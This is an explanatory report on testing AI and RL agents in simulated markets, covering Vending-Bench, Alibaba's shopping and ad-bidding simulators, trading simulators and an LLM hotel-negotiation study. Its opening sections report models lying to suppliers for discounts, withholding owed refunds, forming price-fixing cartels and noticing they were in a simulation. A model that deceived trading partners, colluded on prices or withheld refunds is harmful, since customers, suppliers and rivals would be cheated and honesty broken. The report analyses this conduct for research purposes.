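### Lies, cartels and unpaid refunds

Newer models make far more money in the simulation, and some of them do it dishonestly. According to the published instructions for Vending-Bench 2, the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year. Some runs also included an instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance.

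Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026. According to the website Claude World, it got a 40 per cent discount by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had also bought from competitors. In its review of the year, it listed not paying refunds as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. In the Arena, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism.

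In the Arena games of July 2026, Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle. Once the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it lowered its own price to $2.14 the next day. Sol then complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

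The Arena's rules encourage agents both to agree on prices and to break those agreements. Andon Labs writes that customers there almost always choose the cheapest option. If three machines share the market at $2.15, each earns about 22 cents for every bottle sold by any of the three. If one machine drops to $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15, it takes nearly all the sales and its earnings rise to 64 cents. An agreement protects each agent from losing its sales this way, but each can also profit by breaking it. On a real street, many people would probably buy from the nearest machine and never notice a one-cent difference.

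The models also faced few consequences for dishonesty. Agents could report each other to the management, but it never intervened. Andon Labs lists the day, season, weather and price among the factors that determine sales, but does not mention reputation. If reputation has no effect, an agent saves $3.50 by ignoring a justified claim for that amount. A real shop that earns $1 per sale would lose $4 if the customer made their next four purchases elsewhere.

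Even so, withholding refunds did not guarantee a win. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds. But it finished second in the July Arena games, with about $7,000 to Sol's total of about $7,400, according to TechFeed.

Models given the same instruction behaved differently, so the instruction alone did not produce the misconduct. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but Andon Labs found no deception by it. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, but the article's source is Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. In the September 2026 runs, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods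 it had not paid for.

These comparisons are based on few runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models had the same underlying rate of forming cartels, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

### Business conduct or a move in a game

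All these models were tested in Vending-Bench, but none is known to have been trained in it. This is an important difference from the pricing agents that Calvano and colleagues or Tran and Yu trained. Opus 4.6 already had the tendency, or at least the ability, to lie to suppliers before it entered the simulation, and the instruction and the lack of penalties brought it out. Andon Labs believes that models misbehave when their training environments reward it, but we can't tell from the vending results which training was responsible.

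The models might run a real business the same way, or they may have treated the exercise as a game, in which lying to a supplier is no worse than bluffing at poker.

There is good evidence that the models often recognised that they were in a simulation. Before joining a price agreement, Opus 4.8 considered whether it might be reported and noted that "the sim" allowed competitors to message each other. On another occasion, it declined to collude because this was "probably against the rules". Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. This reasoning resembles a player checking the rules, which makes the poker comparison plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused to collude on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

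However, the game explanation doesn't fit everything Fable 5 did. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". If it thought nothing in the simulation counted, it had no reason to disguise the proposal. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, although simulated insurers, like simulated customers, lose no real money. Andon Labs cautiously suggests that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect. Models may also learn to refuse fraud as a familiar category of crime and have had less practice with price agreements.

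A model's ability to recognise a simulation would be reassuring only if it also reliably knew when it was not in one. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, makes this argument in Inc. Russia's report, saying that people usually understand the difference between a game and real life but that nobody has shown that current models do. A model that runs a real shop and believes it is being tested might withhold real refunds. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the same model in both settings or change only what it believes about the setting, and the Vending-Bench results come from neither kind of test.

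Suspicion can also be bad for business, as a later model's run shows. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, published by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in November 2026, describes a Vending-Bench 2 run by Claude Fable 5.2. The model recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It was partly right, since Andon Labs had published that both were features of the benchmark. But it bargained weakly, placed only small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth.

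## Bidding and trading agents moved from a simulator to a running market

A large website can compare simulated and real results much more directly than the vending studies could. It can train a policy in a simulator and then run an A/B test, in which the new policy serves part of the real traffic while another policy serves the rest. The test shows whether the new policy does better, regardless of what the simulator predicted.

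### Simulated shoppers on Taobao

Taobao is a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) wanted the site's search engine to learn by RL which products to show first. Experimenting on real customers would have lost sales while the engine learned, so they built simulated customers.

Each visit begins with a customer's search request. The engine responds with a list of numbers that determines how it ranks the products, and the customer buys something, turns the page or leaves. The engine receives a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

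Shi and colleagues first collected about 400 million records by showing some of Taobao's real customers products ranked at random. They then trained one neural network to generate simulated customers and another to distinguish them from real ones. The first network tended to produce only the most common kinds of customer, so they also rewarded it for variety and for matching the real mix. They trained the simulated customers' behaviour in a similar way, rewarding actions that passed for those of real customers. They trained a model of the ranking engine at the same time, because customers fitted to one fixed engine might behave unrealistically once the ranking changed.

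A million simulated customers closely matched real ones in their mix of search categories and spending power, and in how often each group bought something. This match is reassuring about how customers behave with a random engine, but it gives less assurance about how they would respond to the different engine that training is meant to find.

Shi and colleagues found that the simulator was indeed less accurate for engines unlike the one in the records. A powerful learning algorithm could find rankings that sold well in the simulation and badly on the real site. Most actions in the records had a small norm, which is the length of the list of numbers when treated as a vector. They therefore reduced the reward *r* for any action *a* with a larger norm:

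$$r' = \frac{r}{1+\rho\,\max(\lVert a\rVert-\mu,\;0)}$$

With $\rho$ set to 1 and $\mu$ to 0.01, a purchase earns 0.67 instead of 1 if the action has a norm of 0.51, so the engine prefers this action to an unpenalised one only if it leads to at least 1.5 times as many simulated purchases. On the real site, an engine trained with the penalty sold more than one trained without it. This is fairly direct evidence that the unpenalised engine had learned to exploit errors in the simulator. The penalty is crude, though, because it depends only on the size of an action, and a small action can still be unlike anything in the records.

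The engine also beat two engines trained directly on the records, without a simulator. Customers bought something on 10.1 per cent of the pages it showed, compared with 9.6 and 9.8 per cent for the other two, and revenue was more than 2 per cent higher. The other two engines had learned to imitate rankings from the random engine that led to a purchase. Shi and colleagues do not report how the engine compared with Taobao's normal search engine or how long the tests ran. They also tested whether the engine still worked on data from a month later, but only in other simulators.

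*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that *Virtual-Taobao* has no specific products and that the engine's actions do not affect the customer's next round. The simulator also draws each new customer from the same distribution, however bad the last customer's results were, so an engine trained in it could not learn that irritating customers makes them less likely to return.

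*UserArena* (2026) tests simulated shoppers in a more useful way, by measuring how well they predict the gain from a change of policy, which is what a designer needs to know. It takes two policies that a real platform had compared in an A/B test and compares them again on 10,000 simulated users. The best simulator reproduced 71 per cent of the real difference in clicks per page, an error of 29 per cent, while the next best was off by about 58 per cent. The test covers only one pair of policies, and the same simulator might do worse with another.

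### An advertising simulator that ranked bidders badly

Alibaba also sells advertising space by auction, and provides software that bids for advertisers. An advertiser sets a budget, and the software bids for as much valuable space as it can win during the day. About a million advertisers may compete for each opportunity to show an advertisement. The platform therefore roughly estimates what the opportunity is worth to each advertiser and passes only about 100 of them to a second stage, where it calculates more accurate values. The winner pays a price based on the second-highest bid.

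Developers usually trained bidding agents in a simulator that replays an advertiser's past second-stage auctions, according to *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo and colleagues, 2022). The simulated bidder wins each auction if it bids more than that auction's recorded price.

This leaves out the first stage. Suppose an advertiser's bids got it into 100 second-stage auctions, and higher bids would have got it into 150. The simulator has records of only the 100, so it understates what higher bids can win. It can also overstate what they win, because it keeps every price fixed, while rivals who start losing may raise their bids. The two errors can work in opposite directions, so there is no simple correction.

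Mou and colleagues tried ten bidding policies in the simulator and in live A/B tests. The simulated score is the value a policy won as a share of the most it could have won.

| Rank in the simulator | Simulated score | Change in the live test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.912 | −2.5% |
| 2 | 0.873 | +3.1% |
| 3 | 0.866 | −3.2% |
| 4 | 0.866 | +1.2% |
| 5 | 0.859 | +4.3% |
| 6 | 0.856 | +4.3% |
| 7 | 0.854 | +4.4% |
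| 8 | 0.843 | −1.5% |
| 9 | 0.843 | +3.6% |
| 10 | 0.811 | +3.8% |

The policy that looked best in the simulator came ninth of the ten in the live tests. The simulator's top five policies gained an average of 0.6 per cent in those tests, while its bottom five gained 2.9 per cent. With only ten policies, the correlation of −0.48 between the two rankings could well be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the simulator could pick the best policy.

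The score may still be useful for rejecting bad policies. All ten scored above 0.8, and Mou and colleagues say a score below 0.7 does indicate a poor bidder.

### Learning on real traffic within limits

Mou and colleagues replaced the simulator with careful experiments on the real system. Their software starts from a bidder that the platform already trusts and tries bids slightly above or below that bidder's. Within this range, it favours bids that the policy in training expects to do well. The largest allowed change in a bid, $\xi$, is

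$$\xi = \frac{\epsilon}{L\,\gamma^{t_1}\,\Delta T}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the loss the platform will accept over the day, and *L* is the most that a one-unit change in one bid could alter the value won from then on. The experiment starts in period $t_1$ and lasts $\Delta T$ periods, and $\gamma$ discounts later results. For example, if the platform accepts a loss of 50, *L* is 2, the experiment lasts five periods and there is no discounting, bids can change by up to 5. The guarantee depends on *L* being accurate, and *L* in turn depends on assumptions about how many more auctions a higher bid can win.

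In a live test with 1,300 advertisers, this exploration reduced the value won by 1.83 per cent, well within the 5 per cent limit. Random changes that did not favour promising bids reduced it by 3.32 per cent.

Mou and colleagues then alternated between collecting data and retraining, using an RL method that is conservative about bids missing from the data. Most of the improvement came before any exploration. The initial policy, trained only on records of the trusted bidder, won 3.20 per cent more value than a bidder newly trained in the simulator. After three rounds of exploration and retraining, the lead was 3.75 per cent.

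That extra half point is small compared with the variation between training runs. In another live comparison, bidders from ten training runs that differed only in their random numbers won between 0.5 per cent less and 3.0 per cent more than the simulator-trained bidder, with an average gain of 1.3 per cent. The evidence that learning from real records works better than learning from this simulator is therefore stronger than the evidence that exploration helps.

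Meta also limits its live experiments. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Meta's system multiplies the existing bidder's bids by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, then trains a new bidder on the results without further live experiments. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026) still calls trial and error on a live advertising system infeasible because of the financial and safety risks. This is probably true of unrestricted experiments, but Alibaba and Meta have both run restricted ones.

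A bidder that learns only from records tends to stay close to what earlier bidders did. In *Permutation Equivariant Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Bai and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba team therefore returned to simulation, with a simulator learned from the records. The simulator uses the situations and bids of all the advertisers to predict what happens next. The method lowers the predicted reward wherever the simulator is uncertain, which should discourage the bidder from exploiting the simulator's errors. This penalty is more precise than *Virtual-Taobao*'s penalty on large actions. The team reports better results than existing methods in real-world experiments, but its method still assumes that the other advertisers do not change their policies.

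Platforms can also use the records to estimate how a new policy would perform without running it. Standard methods give more weight to recorded outcomes that the new policy would make more likely. These methods fail in an advertising auction because only the winning advertisement appears, so nobody knows whether users would have clicked on the others. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) proposes treating the result of an auction as uncertain to get round this problem. In a two-week live test, its method predicted the direction of changes in click rates with 92 per cent accuracy. That would help a platform choose which policies to try, although the figure doesn't measure how well the method predicts the size of a change.

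### AuctionNet and the benchmarks built on it

Researchers outside the large platforms cannot run such tests. In *AuctionNet*, Su, Huo and colleagues (2024) gave them a public simulator based on Alibaba's advertising system. It generates artificial opportunities to show advertisements, and 48 bidders of seven types compete for them. The published dataset has 10 million opportunities and over 500 million auction records. More than 1,500 teams used the simulator in a 2024 competition.

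AuctionNet assumes that bidders know how likely each user is to click and to buy. Real bidding software has only estimates, and an advertiser is more likely to win an auction when it has overestimated the value. Nothing in the simulator trains a policy to correct for this.

Su and colleagues compared 100,000 generated opportunities with 100,000 real ones. The users' characteristics and shopping habits were similar overall, with some biases, for example in the number of customers at one level of Taobao's loyalty scheme. The evidence about the value of the opportunities is less convincing. Su and colleagues call their predictions accurate because the mean squared error is smaller than the standard deviation of the real values, but the two are in different units. For average values by product category, they give the error as 0.00496 and the standard deviation as 0.00573. If 0.00496 is really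 a squared error, always guessing the overall average would have done far better, with a squared error of about 0.00003. If it is the square root of the mean squared error, the predictions explain only about a quarter of the variation. Su and colleagues report no live test.

*AIGB-R1* (2026) trains bidders in an environment built on AuctionNet and checks that environment against AuctionNet's data. Because that data came from simulated bidders, a good match shows only that the new simulator reproduces the old one. The check would not catch errors in how AuctionNet models real auctions.

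In AuctionNet's standard test, one bidder at a time competes against the recorded bids of the others. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets all 48 bidders act at once. The bidders sometimes all bid low, which reduced the platform's revenue. The standard test could not reveal this behaviour.

Bidding low can save advertisers money when they all do it. Suppose an opportunity is worth 10, 8 and 6 to three advertisers, who each bid what it is worth to them, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The first advertiser wins and pays 8. If all three halve their bids, the first still wins but pays only 4. If it alone halved its bid, against recorded bids of 8 and 6, it would lose. Yang and colleagues describe the low bids as collusion, but the bidders had learned from past records and not by competing with one another, so a shared habit seems a better explanation.

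To prevent the low bids, Yang and colleagues set a minimum price at 80 per cent of the lowest winning cost in the original data. This minimum protects the platform's simulated revenue, but the benchmark cannot show how far prices would have fallen without it.

In *PlatformBid*, Yang and colleagues also tested their own bidder, BidFlow, live for 13 days on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, against a carefully tuned bidder already in use there. Each had a third of the traffic. BidFlow raised spending by 0.30 per cent and target cost, which they treat as a measure of conversions, by 0.68 per cent. They conclude that the benchmark agrees with reality. But they also say the live test corresponds to the version of the benchmark in which two kinds of bidder share the market, and in that version BidFlow did worse overall than the most similar rival method.

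| Average score of all 48 bidders | BidFlow | Most similar rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Every bidder uses the method, frequent feedback | 348.0 | 311.8 |
| Every bidder uses the method, sparse feedback | 30.6 | 26.6 |
| Half the bidders use it, frequent feedback | 308.8 | 321.9 |
| Half the bidders use it, sparse feedback | 26.5 | 36.3 |

The live test is decent evidence that BidFlow works on Kuaishou, but it provides little evidence on whether *PlatformBid* ranks bidders correctly. Testing that would require comparing many policies, as in the ten-policy comparison at Alibaba.

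### What a replay of the stock market leaves out

Stock traders have a similar problem with recorded prices. Most stock exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted. A limit order states the worst price the trader will accept and stays in the book until someone takes it or the trader cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available. A large market order changes the price because it uses up the best offers and then takes worse ones. This effect, along with the reactions of other traders, is called market impact.

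The usual way to test a trading strategy is to replay past prices and calculate what the strategy would have earned. If an agent buys 1,000 shares at a recorded price of $10.00 and later sells them at $10.06, the replay shows a profit of $60. With 10,000 shares it would show $600, so an agent trained this way learns to trade the largest quantities it can afford.

Now suppose the order book has only 200 shares for sale at $10.00, 300 at $10.05 and 500 at $10.10. The agent buys all 1,000 for $10,065. Later, buyers want 200 shares at $10.06, 300 at $10.02 and 500 at $9.98, so the agent sells its shares for $10,008 and loses $57.

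A replay of the full order book would show this loss, and the agent could learn to split its trade into five orders of 200. If the record shows 200 shares at the best price each time, the replay again gives a profit of 60. In a real market, other traders might notice the buying. For example, each purchase might lead sellers to ask 2 cents more next time, and each sale might lead buyers to offer 2 cents less.

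| | Replay of prices | One large order through the book | Five orders, with other traders reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for 1,000 shares | 10,000 | 10,065 | 10,040 |
| Received for them | 10,060 | 10,008 | 10,020 |
| Profit in dollars | +60 | −57 | −20 |

Splitting the order helps, but the trade still loses money. A replay can't include the 2-cent reactions, because the traders in the record never saw the agent's orders. In *Get Real*, Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019) note that researchers often assume market impact is negligible when orders are small and far enough apart. That assumption may be reasonable for a small investor, but a successful strategy usually attracts more money and then has to trade larger amounts.

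### Scripted traders and realism tests

The simulated exchange ABIDES avoids this problem by letting its background agents respond to new orders. But data that identify individual traders are typically proprietary (Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2022, *Limited or Biased*), so designers can rarely check each agent against a real trader and must check the market as a whole.

Vyetrenko and colleagues collected patterns that researchers had found in many real markets. For example, past returns barely predict the direction of returns more than 20 minutes later, but large price changes tend to follow other large ones. Extreme changes are more common than a normal distribution would predict, and trading in shares is heaviest at the start and end of the day.

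They used these regularities to compare two versions of ABIDES. One had only "zero-intelligence" traders, which ignore the order book and trade on a noisy estimate of the share's value. The other added agents with simple strategies, such as following price trends. The more varied market was more realistic, but both differed significantly from real ones. Vyetrenko and colleagues suggest that agents may have to learn and adapt before a simulation can reproduce how crowds of traders behave.

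Most of these tests would not reveal whether the simulated market responds correctly to a new trader. The measure of market impact comes closest. For each short interval, it calculates how one-sided the trading was:

$$P = \frac{|V_{\text{buy}}-V_{\text{sell}}|}{V_{\text{buy}}+V_{\text{sell}}}$$

If traders buy 700 shares and sell 300, *P* is 0.4. The researchers then fit the curve $M = \alpha P^{\beta}$ to show how the average price change *M* grows with *P*. But in real data, good news can cause both heavy buying and a higher price. A simulator could therefore reproduce the curve exactly and still predict the wrong outcome when an agent buys for no reason that others would recognise.

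Passing the tests is also weak evidence that the simulated traders make decisions like real ones. *Get Real* cites an earlier study in which traders that placed orders at random reproduced the behaviour of prices, the gap between buying and selling prices, and market impact. This is helpful for some purposes, because it means the exchange's rules account for much of what happens and the traders' strategies matter less.

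Other traders' habits can affect a trading agent's costs. Liu and colleagues used RL to train investors with different human weaknesses in a version of ABIDES. Investors who made random errors, or who took more risks after losses than after gains, made it easier for others to trade without moving the price. Short-sighted, optimistic and pessimistic investors made it harder. This suggests that an agent trained among investors unlike those in the real market could misjudge how much it can buy without moving the price. Because the experiment took place entirely in simulation, it does not show which of these weaknesses matters most on a real exchange.

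### Learned markets and their loopholes

A designer can fit a model to past data to simulate the market's response, instead of scripting traders. Such a model can be wrong about situations that were rare in the data, and trial-and-error training will steer a trading agent towards the errors that make money.

Suppose a learned simulator predicts that a single order for 1,000 shares raises the price from 10.00 to 10.10 dollars, but that an order for 100 shares has no effect. Both predictions could be roughly right for isolated orders. An agent could then buy 1,000 shares in ten small orders at 10.00, buy another 1,000 in one large order at no more than 10.10, and sell all 2,000 in small orders at 10.10. It would make at least 100 dollars without knowing anything about the company, and it could repeat this all day. On a real exchange, twenty small sales in a row would push the price back down.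 A realism test based on ordinary trading might never reveal this loophole, because ordinary traders do not trade this way. The norm penalty reduced the same kind of failure on Taobao.

*An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, presented by Zhang and Yu at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, describes a learned simulator meant to solve the problem of replay. Zhang and Yu took minute-by-minute prices from 2019 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the NASDAQ-100 share index, divided them into rising, falling and uncertain periods, and trained ten agents on different periods. Each agent imitated an imaginary expert who knew future prices and bought before large rises. Another network learned to combine the ten agents' proposed trades into a prediction of the next price. An RL agent then traded in this market, where its orders joined those of the other ten.

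The simulated price responds to the agent, but the response is probably not market impact. The ten imitators never traded in the real market, so their proposals cannot have moved the recorded prices. If they tend to propose buying just before the price rises, the network will learn that buying goes with rising prices. That correlation helps forecast the price but does not show how much an additional order would raise it.

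Zhang and Yu tested the trained agent on 12 periods of past prices that it had not seen.

| Average over 12 periods | Agent trained in the simulator | Buying and holding | RL agent trained on past prices | Imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1.98% | 0.96% | 0.97% | −0.64% |
| Largest fall in value | 4.97% | 9.11% | 9.11% | 2.98% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.0008 | −0.0006 | −0.0006 | 0.0044 |

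The agent had higher returns than buying and holding, and smaller losses. Holding fewer shares explains only part of this. An investor who kept half the money in cash would have gained about 9.3 per cent in rising markets and lost 7.1 per cent in falling ones, while the agent gained 12.2 per cent and lost 6.6 per cent. Zhang and Yu also claim that the agent had the best risk-adjusted returns, but the imitation agent had a higher Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk, despite losing money on average.

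We can learn little about the simulator from the comparison with the other RL agent, because that agent's results are almost identical to buying and holding. More importantly, all 12 tests were replays. Zhang and Yu themselves criticise replay for ignoring market impact, which their agent was supposed to learn about. These tests therefore could not have measured the full value of even a perfect simulation of other traders' reactions.

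They plan to add an order book and then try the agent in paper trading, where it follows live prices without placing real orders. This would test the agent on new data and reveal some practical problems, such as delays. But paper trading, like replay, cannot show how other traders would react to the agent's orders, because those orders never reach the exchange. Testing the simulated reactions would require real orders, perhaps small ones at first, with limits on losses like those Alibaba set for its bidders.

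## A hotel-booking simulation whose result did not survive checking

Alibaba could compare its simulator's predictions with live auctions. Researchers cannot do that when the market they simulate does not exist yet, but they can still check whether the simulation supports their conclusions. In September 2026, two researchers at a company called Blossom AI did this for their simulation of AI agents that book hotel rooms. The simulation had indicated that two marketplace rules raised welfare. After the checks, the researchers no longer claimed to know whether the rules helped.

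Zhu and Chang (2026) had raised a related worry in May in *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails*, which simulated two competing hotels, one of which learned its prices by RL. When that hotel was rewarded only for revenue, it charged 122 to 128 per room on average. When it also learned to match its rival's pattern of prices, it charged about 140. They conclude that plausible revenue can hide undisciplined pricing. Their example is not ideal, because the versions that charged less also earned less, at about 94 per available room against 108. The problem was therefore already partly visible in the revenue figures, unlike in the booking simulation's headline figure.

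### Two rules and a change of format

A buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate a hotel package over several turns. Two rules limit the seller. The first stops it from asking about the buyer's budget, because it could use the answer to set its price. The second stops it from forcing optional extras into the base price. The simulation used Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, for both agents, in three sizes from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

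The researchers compared negotiations with and without the rules. Average welfare, the sum of both sides' surpluses, was higher under the rules for all three models. But agents under the rules also used a different offer format and a different procedure for choosing among offers. The researchers then gave both groups the same format and procedure, so that only the rules differed.

| Model | Effect on welfare, first version | Effect with the same format and procedure |
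|---|---|---|
| Smallest | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| Middle | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| Largest | +28.8 | +23.8 |

Most of the gain disappeared for the smallest model, and the effect turned negative for the middle one. The largest model lost only 5 points. This may be because a clear format helps a weak model put together a sensible offer, whether or not any rule applies, while a stronger model needs less help. The differences between the models may also be partly due to chance, since the results varied a lot from run to run.

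This mistake is easy to make because enforcing a rule against forced extras requires a program that can tell the extras from the room, and the natural way to get one is to make sellers list them separately. A platform that planned to introduce the rule and the separate-listing form together could reasonably test them together, but it would have to credit any gain to the two combined.

### Repeating the largest effects

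With the format fixed, the largest model still showed a gain of 23.8. The researchers then reran the negotiations for the four simulated buyers whom the rules had helped most. The effect for these four had averaged 229 in the original single runs. Over three runs per buyer, with and without the rules, it averaged 37.6, with a 95 per cent interval from −34.2 to 109.3.

Some fall was to be expected, because picking the largest effects tends to select lucky runs, just as picking the best-looking policy tends to select one that the simulator overestimates. The overall gain of 23.8 was not necessarily exaggerated as much, because the buyers with the worst results had probably been unlucky and would have improved if the researchers had repeated those runs too.

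About half of the variation in the repeated results came from differences between runs with the same buyer and the same rules. The researchers estimate that the true effect would have to be around 181 for a test of this size to detect it reliably. They also calculated that an average of at least 37.6 would appear half the time if each buyer's effect were equally likely to be positive or negative. With only four buyers, this calculation could not have met the usual standard of one in 20, because chance alone would make all four effects positive one time in 16.

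Three runs of one buyer give a better estimate for that buyer than one run would, but even more runs would not show how the rules would affect anyone else. The researchers therefore averaged each buyer's runs and based the interval on the four averages. Treating each run as a separate buyer would have narrowed the interval without adding information about other buyers.

Run-to-run variation also affects much larger tests of language models. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 set-ups of AI programming agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of a single set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of two or three points based on one run may be noise. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which should make them always pick their most likely next word, did not remove the variation. An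 average over four buyers can vary far more than these averages over 500 tasks.

### Sellers who earned less when told to earn more

The rules are meant to restrain sellers who pursue profit at the buyer's expense. To test whether the language-model sellers behaved this way, the researchers varied how strongly the instructions told them to seek profit. Sellers given the stronger instructions earned 33.8 on average, while those given the ordinary instructions earned 57.5.

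A seller that presses too hard can lose the booking, so sellers trying to earn more could still have made less profit by bargaining poorly. The lower profit could also be due to chance, because the check used only three buyers and two runs for each. The instructions called the sellers "self-interested", but that did not guarantee that they would pursue profit effectively, and the researchers could not show that they did.

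Newer models have passed a stricter check. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played a game in which a seller can spend 8 to adapt a product for one buyer, raising its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. In one version, the buyer may buy at 15 or not at all, so it wants the product only if the seller has adapted it. Adapting therefore earns the seller 15 − 8 = 7, and sellers adapted in all 288 games of this version. In another version, the buyer can refuse to pay 15 and name its own price after the seller has spent the 8. A seller who expects an offer close to zero has no reason to adapt the product, and no seller did. In an earlier experiment with people under these same rules, sellers adapted in 67 per cent of pairs.

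These results could have come from memory, because the game is a textbook problem. Yao and colleagues therefore changed the numbers so that the buyer would pay the fixed price even for the unadapted product. Adapting the product then only added to the seller's costs, and none of the 48 sellers given this choice did so. This is a better check than varying the instructions, because the right response is known in advance. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit, and no investment decision changed. If a seller already makes the most profitable choice, stronger wording cannot improve that choice.

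Smaller models did worse in a related game, where the agent made the investment itself and dealt with a pricing program. Opus and Sol invested the best amount in all 768 decisions. When the agent also set the price, it could earn 137 on average, but GPT-5.6 Luna earned 88.9 less than that and Claude Haiku 5.5 earned 31.8 less. These losses fell to 37.2 and 5.1 when the instructions explained how the program would react. The smaller models therefore seem to have struggled mainly with predicting the other side, which could also explain why they gained nothing from pressing harder as hotel sellers.

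Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Erlei and Meub's simulated expert market, GPT-5.1, a much more capable model than Qwen2.5, did not respond to the incentives created by its own price margins. The game with Opus and Sol had one round, a few choices and a stated payoff for every outcome. A hotel negotiation has several turns, and the seller has to find out what the buyer wants, so good results in the simpler game may not carry over.

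### Moving surplus and creating it

The researchers also replaced the language-model seller with two scripted ones whose behaviour they knew exactly, as positive controls like the agents that Tran and Yu told to punish price cuts. One maximised its profit, and the other forced extras on buyers even when the extras cost more than they were worth. The table shows what changed when the rules applied. The seller's change is the change in welfare minus the buyers' gain.

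| Scripted seller | Buyers' surplus | Seller's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Bundles wastefully | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

Buyers gained the same amount with both sellers, but welfare fell with one and rose with the other. Counting only buyers' gains, as Magentic Marketplace does, would have made the rules look equally good in both cases.

For example, suppose a hotel room costs 70 to provide and is worth 120 to a guest. Breakfast costs 8 and is worth 20, while a spa pass costs 10 and is worth only 5.

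| Package | Price | Guest's surplus | Hotel's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room and breakfast | 130 | 10 | 52 | 62 |
| Room and breakfast | 118 | 22 | 40 | 62 |
| Room only | 98 | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Room and spa pass | 115 | 10 | 35 | 45 |

If a rule lowers the price of the room with breakfast from 130 to 118, the guest gains 12 and the hotel loses 12, so welfare stays at 62. If the rule instead leads the hotel to sell the room alone at 98, the guest again gains 12, but the hotel loses 24 and welfare falls, because the guest misses a breakfast worth more to them than it costs the hotel. If the hotel had been forcing the spa pass on the guest, selling the room alone at 98 would still give the guest 12 more, but welfare would rise by 5 because the hotel would no longer provide something that costs more than it is worth to the guest.

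A profit-maximising hotel that knows what the guest will pay includes breakfast and omits the spa pass, because that package creates the most surplus the hotel can take. The profit-maximising script likewise already produced the highest possible welfare, so no rule could have raised it. The loss of 24.5 must have come from changes in what was sold, such as worthwhile extras left out or bookings that fell through, and not from lower prices.

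Whether the two rules create welfare therefore depends on how sellers behave without them. The incentive check did not show whether the language-model sellers behaved more like the profit-maximising script or the wasteful one, and they may resemble neither.

### Invalid and inconclusive results

From this experience, the researchers drew up four checks for a simulation to pass before anyone uses it to support a claim about a market rule:

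1. The seller responds to its incentive in the way the claim assumes.
2. Only the rule differs between the two groups.
3. The effect is larger than random variation between runs would explain.
4. The results count all the surplus, showing the buyer's and the seller's shares as well as the total.

A result is "invalid" if a known flaw rules out the claimed interpretation. It is "inconclusive" if the question makes sense but there is too little data to answer it. The first version of the hotel study is invalid because it failed the second check. The corrected version passed the second and fourth checks but was inconclusive on the first and third. It is therefore inconclusive overall, since passing one check does not make up for falling short on another. Neither verdict means that the rules have no effect. The results still describe how Qwen2.5 behaved, but they don't show how the rules would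 affect sellers who pursue profit.

The same caution applies to their own checks, because all the language-model results come from one model family, which played both buyer and seller. Two copies of a model may be gentler with each other than two rivals would be. The researchers suggest pairing models from different families as the easiest way to test this.

Results from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* suggest that the choice of model family could matter a great deal. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers kept an average of 70 per cent of the surplus with Qwen models, 50 per cent with Google's and 40 per cent with OpenAI's. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to other companies' models. If Qwen2.5 concedes as much when selling, rules that protect buyers have less harm to prevent. The weakest group of models in that study also accepted contracts that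 lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. Results from small models may therefore include losses that stronger models would avoid.

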